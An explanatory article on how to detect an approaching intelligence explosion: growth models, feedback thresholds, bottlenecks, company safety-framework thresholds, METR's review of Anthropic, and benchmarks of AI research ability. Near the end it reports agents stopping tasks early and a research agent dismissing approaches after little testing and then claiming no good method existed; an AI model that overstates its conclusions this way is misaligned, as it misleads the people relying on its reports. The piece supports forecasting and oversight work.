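# Warning signs of an approaching intelligence explosion

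## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as a sign of one

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

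Good's argument began with a machine already more intelligent than any human, but the current version can start earlier. AI systems already write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the way developers train the next system. If the next system is better at this work, it speeds up development of the one after it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it again. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They grant that this kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it could take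 over.

The loop can run through software or hardware, with very different delays. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time a leading developer needs to train a new model. Better chip technology takes many months to pass through the factories, and new chip factories take years to build. Davidson et al. expect companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. The earliest signs should therefore come from software research, most of which happens inside a handful of companies.

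Chan and colleagues, writing on 28 September 2026, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. They contrast it with the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. Their definition includes both a fourfold speed-up (two years of progress in six months) and a 120-fold one (ten years in one month). They concede in a note that a precise, measurable definition remains work for the future, and Davidson and colleagues call any particular threshold fairly arbitrary. Observers therefore have no agreed threshold to wait for.

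Some economists define an intelligence explosion much more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Simple arithmetic can produce this result, as in an example from Ray Solomonoff that Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and by the end of the fourth year infinitely many doublings have taken place. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and the equation stops describing the world at some point before the infinite date. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The strict definition is useful in mathematics,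 but no measurement will ever be infinite, so "years into months" is the definition that can be checked against evidence.

### Growth and acceleration

Four terms recur in the evidence. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them or test research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and it doubles when the compute needed halves. An AI system's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score.

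Davidson and colleagues count progress as accelerating when each step in capability arrives sooner than the last. Suppose the best system today has a time horizon of one hour, meaning it can complete one-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 3.3 hours after one year and nearly 11 hours after two. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 8 hours and then 64. Neither case counts as acceleration, because each doubling takes as long as the one before, although both curves seem to take off on a chart with a linear scale. Progress would be accelerating if the doubling time fell from seven months to four.

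The numbers are close to real estimates. Chan and colleagues estimate that METR's measure doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling has the same height, steady exponential growth is a straight line and acceleration bends it upward. The Epoch index behaves much like a logarithm because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, its scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On that index, steady progress means gaining the same number of points each year, and acceleration means gaining more points a year than before. The same progress can bend upward on one measure and stay straight on another. Ord points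 out that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure, so they have no standard scale for settling disagreements.

A doubling time can shorten for several reasons, including that developers simply spent more. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. In practice those inputs have kept growing, so detecting self-sustaining acceleration requires estimating how fast AI would have improved without that growth, which takes a model as well as data.

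### Automation is not acceleration

An indicator can track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves, or whether the first causes the second. Chan and colleagues list the first two separately among the things that would help detect the start of an explosion. The causal link is harder to observe than either, but it distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a research boom that happens to use a lot of AI.

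It is easy to confuse how much AI speeds up AI research with how much of that research AI does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, treats the degree to which AI is accelerating AI research, the causal link in an intelligence explosion, as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. But one of the triggers it suggests for abandoning the assumption of slow progress is that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. That share measures who does the work, and it can pass 50 per cent without the work going any faster.

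Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham and colleagues point to industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has required ever more research effort. Suppose a laboratory must double its effort every year to maintain its pace. It starts with 100 researchers, stops hiring, and lets AI supply the rest. After one year AI does the work of 100 people, which is half the total. After two years it does the work of 300, or 75 per cent, and after three years the work of 700, or 87.5 per cent. AI now does most of the research, yet the doubling time of the laboratory's products has not changed. Progress would have slowed without AI, which replaced the hiring that used to keep it steady. For progress to accelerate, total effort would have to more than double each year.

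*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as an early stage of Good's feedback loop. Others see it as more like the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which are useful tools in work that people still direct. Figures for AI's share of the work cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides expect that share to rise.

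Progress can also speed up with little automation if compute grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate, at the same quality and cost as human researchers, from research that it has automated. Slow adoption or regulation may keep people in jobs that a machine could do. Such a company would report that AI does a modest share of its research, but it might still be able to speed up quickly once it changed its practices.

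### Four patterns that look alike at first

Even if progress has sped up partly because of AI, what comes next is still uncertain. The table shows four patterns, using invented figures for how many months each successive doubling takes.

| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast steady growth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One-off jump in speed | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
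| Spurt that fizzles out | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

By the third doubling, every row shows a four-month doubling time. The jump, the spurt and the self-sustaining acceleration have also taken about the same time to get there, 15 or 16 months. At the fourth doubling they differ by about a month in each direction, but estimates of METR's current doubling time already differ by that much, from about three months to four and a half. The rows become easy to tell apart only at the fifth and sixth doublings. By then, the self-sustaining acceleration has been under way for nearly two years and progress is almost four times as fast as it was at the start.

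Fast, steady exponential growth is the easiest pattern to mistake for an explosion, because large numbers impress people and an exponential curve always looks steepest at its latest point. The growth may also flatten out later, since, as Ord notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve is very close to an exponential.

A one-off jump happens when automation multiplies the pace of progress, which then stays at the new level. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial jump when AI first takes over a feedback loop, but they are very unsure of its size. Progress might become twice as fast over the transition, or a hundred times as fast. They would still call this an intelligence explosion if replacing human researchers made progress much faster without any further acceleration, but Chan and colleagues require self-sustaining acceleration for an explosion driven by software. A hundredfold jump would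 be an emergency on either definition for a government with a few months to react. The choice of definition matters more for predicting what happens after the jump.

A "growth spurt" starts like an explosion but slows as there is less left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of model-building than at others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second to a tenth brings the total from 2 units to 1.1, which nearly doubles overall efficiency. Another tenfold cut brings the total to 1.01, a further gain of only about 9 per cent. Some processes also have a ceiling. Code that runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, for example, can at most double its efficiency.

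A spurt could still be large. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that a software-driven explosion would slow only after about a thousandfold gain in effective compute (compute adjusted for software efficiency). They estimate that this gain is as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

In self-sustaining acceleration, each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. The ratio in the last row of the table comes from a worked example by Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. Physical limits eventually halt this kind of process too. A spurt and a self-sustaining acceleration can therefore be the same process, stopped early in one case and late in the other, which is a large part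 of why they are hard to tell apart from early data.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort the statistics they use to follow booms and recessions by timing, and the same labels are useful for an intelligence explosion. Leading indicators move before an event, coincident indicators move along with it, and lagging indicators move afterwards. Tests of whether AI can do research and the share of research that AI carries out inside companies are candidates for leading indicators. The growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of capability scores are coincident, because they measure the acceleration itself. Wider productivity and economic output probably lag.

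Indicators that give early warning can also give false alarms. In the imaginary laboratory above, any alarm tied to AI's share of research would have gone off even though nothing was accelerating. A coincident indicator avoids that mistake, but its reading may arrive late even when the quantity it measures changes on time. Companies use new systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a system may already have worked on its successor by the time outsiders score it at release. It may then take several more releases for a trend to become visible.

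Lagging indicators might never move. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while the broader abilities that matter to the economy advance slowly, perhaps for lack of data. Economic statistics could therefore stay flat during an explosion inside the laboratories.

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on one, and building monitoring systems that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend existing trends. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which signals deserve weight. Economists can check their leading indicators against past recessions, but there is no past intelligence explosion to check against, so calling an indicator "leading" here depends on a theory of how research effort turns into progress.

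## What growth models say to measure

Charles Jones set out a standard economic model of research in 1995. In it, researchers add to a stock of ideas, and the size of that stock makes the next idea easier or harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues apply this model to AI, with algorithmic efficiency (A) as the stock of ideas. Human researchers improve it, and so does AI, by an amount that depends on its capability (C). Better algorithms in turn make AI more capable, which creates a feedback loop. The basic version holds staff and compute fixed, so any acceleration must come from this loop.

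The links in the loop are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if:

(effect of A on its own improvement) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on the improvement of A) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If A is 1 per cent larger, researchers have to add 1 per cent more to it each month to keep the growth rate the same.

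As an example with invented values, suppose the direct effect of A is 0.2, which is low because the easy discoveries run out, and C rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in A. If a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the improvement of A by 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7. If the first doubling of A then takes 12 months, the next two take about 15 and 18, so progress keeps slowing. If we raise the 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.1 and the doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months. A total of 1.1 would be very hard to spot in noisy data. For each doubling to take 76 per cent as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the total would have to be about 1.4.

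An AI loop that leaves the total below 1 can still speed up progress considerably, because laboratories keep hiring. If staff grow at a constant rate, the long-run growth rate of A in this model is inversely proportional to the gap between the total and 1. Without AI, the total in the example is 0.2, a gap of 0.8. With the weaker AI loop, the total is 0.7, a gap of 0.3, so progress ends up about 2.7 times as fast. A doubling in the speed of progress would therefore not be enough to show that the loop had passed the threshold.

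### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, so they calculate how large this effect would need to be, using other quantities they can estimate.

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the research staff and computing chips that went into improving it. Research effort has therefore had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate assumes that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same. For AI to keep progress going without extra staff or compute, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus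 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure is even rougher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

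Both numbers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumed growth rates, all of which fall within the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The first row has the values they chose.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
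| 2.5× | 3× | 18% |
| 3× | 2× | 10% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |

In the last row the threshold falls below 9 per cent, so the same survey answer would imply that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. The method also assumes that algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to hold once feedback becomes strong, so the calibration is least reliable in the situation it is meant to detect.

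The 9 per cent is also uncertain. It relies on the fourfold figure, which comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model later put their productivity at around 12 times the unaided level, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, such a doubling would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. But these were informal polls on Slack, and METR, which collected the results, regarded them as very weak evidence, according to *Anthropic no ha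 puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026).

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the model. The 15 per cent figure is useful mainly because it turns a vague question about feedback into one a company could answer with its own records.

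### Why another estimate is much lower

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9).

The information in their paper is enough to explain a gap this large. The 9 per cent figure assumes that research as a whole speeds up as much as people's work does, but research also needs computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only about 1.6. That is 3 per cent per index point, a fifth of what the loop needs. If staff are actually only twice as productive, the figure drops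 to about 1.5 per cent, a tenth of what the loop needs.

Another method does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. It multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems by the value of a more capable system compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates suggest that one extra index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop would again be five to ten times too weak.

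The tenth is an assumption, because no company publishes the share. It is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the share were half of the research budget, the higher estimate of a point's value would reach the threshold. A shortfall of five to ten times is therefore plausible while AI does a small part of the research, but it could shrink within a year or two.

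Naam also thinks the link is weak because OpenAI's models, working without human help, completed only 86 per cent of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Capability tests suggest that similar models can work alone on coding tasks for hours. Naam accepts that the two kinds of task are not directly comparable, but the large difference is a good reason not to treat a rise in test scores as an equal rise in research.

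Naam also relied on the absence of any acceleration in AI progress, according to the summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That argument is weaker now. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But as the 2.7-fold example shows, a loop below the threshold could also double the pace of progress, so Naam could be wrong about the acceleration and still be right that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

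The same article describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each successive step has required more resources. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If so, research effort has to grow faster to maintain the pace of progress, and AI has to do more of the research before the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself.

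### What could weaken the loop after it starts

An elasticity can change as AI improves. In the invented example, the accelerating loop had a total of 1.1, including 0.9 from capability's effect on research. If that effect fell below 0.8, the acceleration would no longer sustain itself, even though AI would still be improving and doing more of the work.

Experiments are the most disputed bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If AI supplied ten times as many researchers with the same number of chips, each researcher would have a tenth of the compute. Progress could still speed up if they chose better experiments or learned more from small ones. But if every good idea needed a large test, most of the new researchers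 would be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether AI labour can substitute for compute by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are complements, so a shortage of chips would limit progress however many researchers there were. The data were insufficient to show which model is right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes experts who disagree wildly about how much a sudden supply of AI researchers would accelerate progress.

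This matters most for the software loop, which is supposed to work without new hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether software improvements could sustain an explosion on fixed hardware. Even if experiments need little compute, the answer could be no, because some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues set out, better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by the available compute. They also point out that past algorithms may favour large runs because companies expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods that would use it. A company that could not get more chips might look for different methods.

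Data could be a bottleneck too. AI can produce its own training material where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn efficiently from small amounts of data. Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that better algorithms mostly help developers get more out of the data they already have. If the second argument is right, data need not become a bottleneck.

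Human judgement is harder to model. AI might write code and run experiments well but choose poor research questions, in which case people would still set the pace. *Lossy self-improvement* adds that the more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more of the work is lost or repeated. That would gradually weaken the loop even if no single input ran out.

Whitfill and Cunningham find none of the evidence for these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In its report on Anthropic, METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the public version, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outside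 readers cannot check it.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' model treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines how explosive growth can be.

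If each trip round the loop takes three months, capability rises by a finite amount four times a year. The gains can get larger each time, and growth can be faster than any exponential, but capability cannot become infinite by a particular date because only a finite number of trips fit into the time before it. The same is true if the time per trip falls but never drops below some minimum.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of infinitely many generations add up to a finite total and their gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times meet the first condition in Solomonoff's example, where each is half as long as the one before. If they are one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit. Very large gains cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly.

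The condition also shows that doubling time doesn't capture how long each generation takes. If a company doubled its AI's capability in one generation and quadrupled it in the next, the doubling time would halve even if both generations took equally long.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times close to zero. Changes to the software tools around a model take seconds, but he expects the gains from them to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing better training methods takes months. He considers it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens generation times, then settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new model takes about three months. If so, an explosion that fit ten years of progress into one month would need either a much shorter generation time or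 a single new model that delivered the whole gain.

Ord's result also limits what we can learn from measuring an elasticity. A total above 1 shows that growth is accelerating over the measured range, but whether the acceleration continues depends on values that nobody has observed yet. Ord treats such a measurement as limited evidence for an explosion, and he recommends tracking how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall. Near the borderline, small differences in the true values lead to very different outcomes, and current measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect those differences.

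### What observers should measure

Judging by the models, observers should first subtract the effect of growth in compute and staff. METR did part of this at Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. The baseline is a weakness, because METR cautioned, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, and an analysis that subtracts all growth in compute will miss it. For now the loop is partly hidden anyway, because outside investors finance most of the companies' spending.

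Observers should also measure how much research effort rises with each further gain in AI capability, because a one-off jump in research productivity adds nothing further to the feedback loop. This requires measuring the same kind of work repeatedly with successive models.

Measuring that link matters more than refining any other part of the condition, because it is the least known and probably the fastest to change. The table lists the data that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to release.

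| What the model needs | What companies could release |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Training compute for models released since 2024, including the compute used after the main training run; efficiency measured at several scales |
| Growth in research effort | Numbers of researchers and engineers by seniority; compute spent on experiments; total research spending with a suitable price index |
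| Effect of capability on research | Compute spent on running AI for research; the share of technical advances that AI produced; randomised trials of what a more capable model adds; results on real training problems |
| Whether experiments are a bottleneck | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both |

Ord would also measure generation times, and he suggests requiring leading developers to report them. Most of these requests are easy to meet. Asking managers what they would do with twice the compute takes an afternoon, but the ideal version, an experiment that randomly varies teams' staff and compute, would be expensive.

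Companies have reasons to withhold such information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That objection is strongest for the methods behind the gains and much weaker for totals, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Outsiders would learn a great deal from those totals about the strength of the loop, but very little about how to copy it.

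## Tests of research ability and the capability thresholds proposed

The strength of the feedback loop is hard to measure, so many forecasters and companies instead watch for the first AI system that can do a particular kind of research work. The thresholds they propose range from an AI that can do a few days of well-defined work to one that can replace every researcher in a company.

### Milestones for AI researchers

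The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the most detailed list of capability thresholds. It divides AI research into two skills: coding, which lets a company run its experiments faster, and "research taste", the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a company's whole coding staff. Without human help, it gets as much done as the human coders would without AI, using 5 per cent of the company's compute |
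| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace the human researchers too. It has the research taste of the company's best researcher and uses 1 per cent of the compute |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outdo the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best outdoes the median |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the US |
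| Artificial superintelligence | Outdo the best humans by twice as much as they outdo the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The compute limits matter because an AI that needed half of the company's chips to replace its coders would leave far fewer for experiments. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the forecasters would place a superintelligent AI researcher 9 above, and no test against human competitors could confirm that.

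Milestones with similar names can have very different requirements. An automated coder only has to match the human staff, while the earlier "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* had to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Forethought, the research group behind Eth and Davidson's paper, proposes a threshold close to the superhuman AI researcher. It calls this threshold ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can do the work of any remote research worker at a leading AI company, from choosing the questions to testing the finished system. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after developing ASARA, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

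The nearer and much more modest of OpenAI's two goals is to build an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

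The other goal is an "automated AI researcher" that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Sam Altman called this one "a legitimate AI researcher" when he announced both goals in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Neither description includes a pass mark, so outsiders will find it hard to dispute a claim of success.

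### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies also write thresholds into their safety frameworks, the policies that commit them to stronger precautions as their models improve. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

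Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, that it had found no lasting doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A brief burst of progress would not meet this criterion, nor would a doubling caused by extra chips or hiring. Anthropic also judged the model far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

The company's position has since changed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents from November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, in an amended share prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what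 it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anyone who read only the system card would have thought that Anthropic had not reached the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

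METR's figures leave room for disagreement. If AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold speed-up, it accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.6. That range easily includes a doubling, but also a much smaller effect. Outsiders cannot narrow it much, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

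Other companies have set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" level for AI self-improvement, at which a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model would reach the "Critical" level above it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by delivering a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind had one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. A company moving at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's criterion but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

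A company can confirm that it has crossed a threshold based on the pace of progress only after that pace has increased. Thresholds based on ability could give earlier warning if someone can test for the ability.

### How tests of research work are scored

Most tests use tasks that a computer program can mark. In CORE-Bench, an AI must use the code and data behind a published study to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that success rates on this test had risen from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The test can therefore show little further progress.

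*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several other benchmarks, which measure how much an AI can improve something. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, which human experts and AI agents attempt under time limits. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to train a small language model further, and the agent's score depends on how well that model then answers questions.

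The time limit can determine whether AI or human experts do better on a research task. Eth and Davidson noted in early 2025 that AI could beat experts on some AI research tasks in two hours, but that humans did better with more time. Agents may also fail to use the time they have. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, a person told the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped early.

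Researchers can compare methods by measuring how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each one closes. Anthropic did this in a project on whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

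Anthropic runs another test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

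The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results do not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the gain as a real-world training speed-up. The human figure is the time needed to reach a particular score, so it does not show how far an expert could get in a month. The comparison between the two Claude models is more useful, because both started with the same task. It is good evidence of rapid progress at optimising code towards a fixed goal.

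Automatic marking makes such tests objective and easy to repeat, but it excludes research in which nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

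### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues devised a test that avoids both problems, called a "shadow evaluation". They took the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an AI could not find the answers online. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model is used to. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the AI and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

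The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The experimenters had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand. Of the eleven who answered a question about errors, nine expected the agents to get stuck on some they could not resolve.

The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and discarded them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no good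 method of the required kind existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

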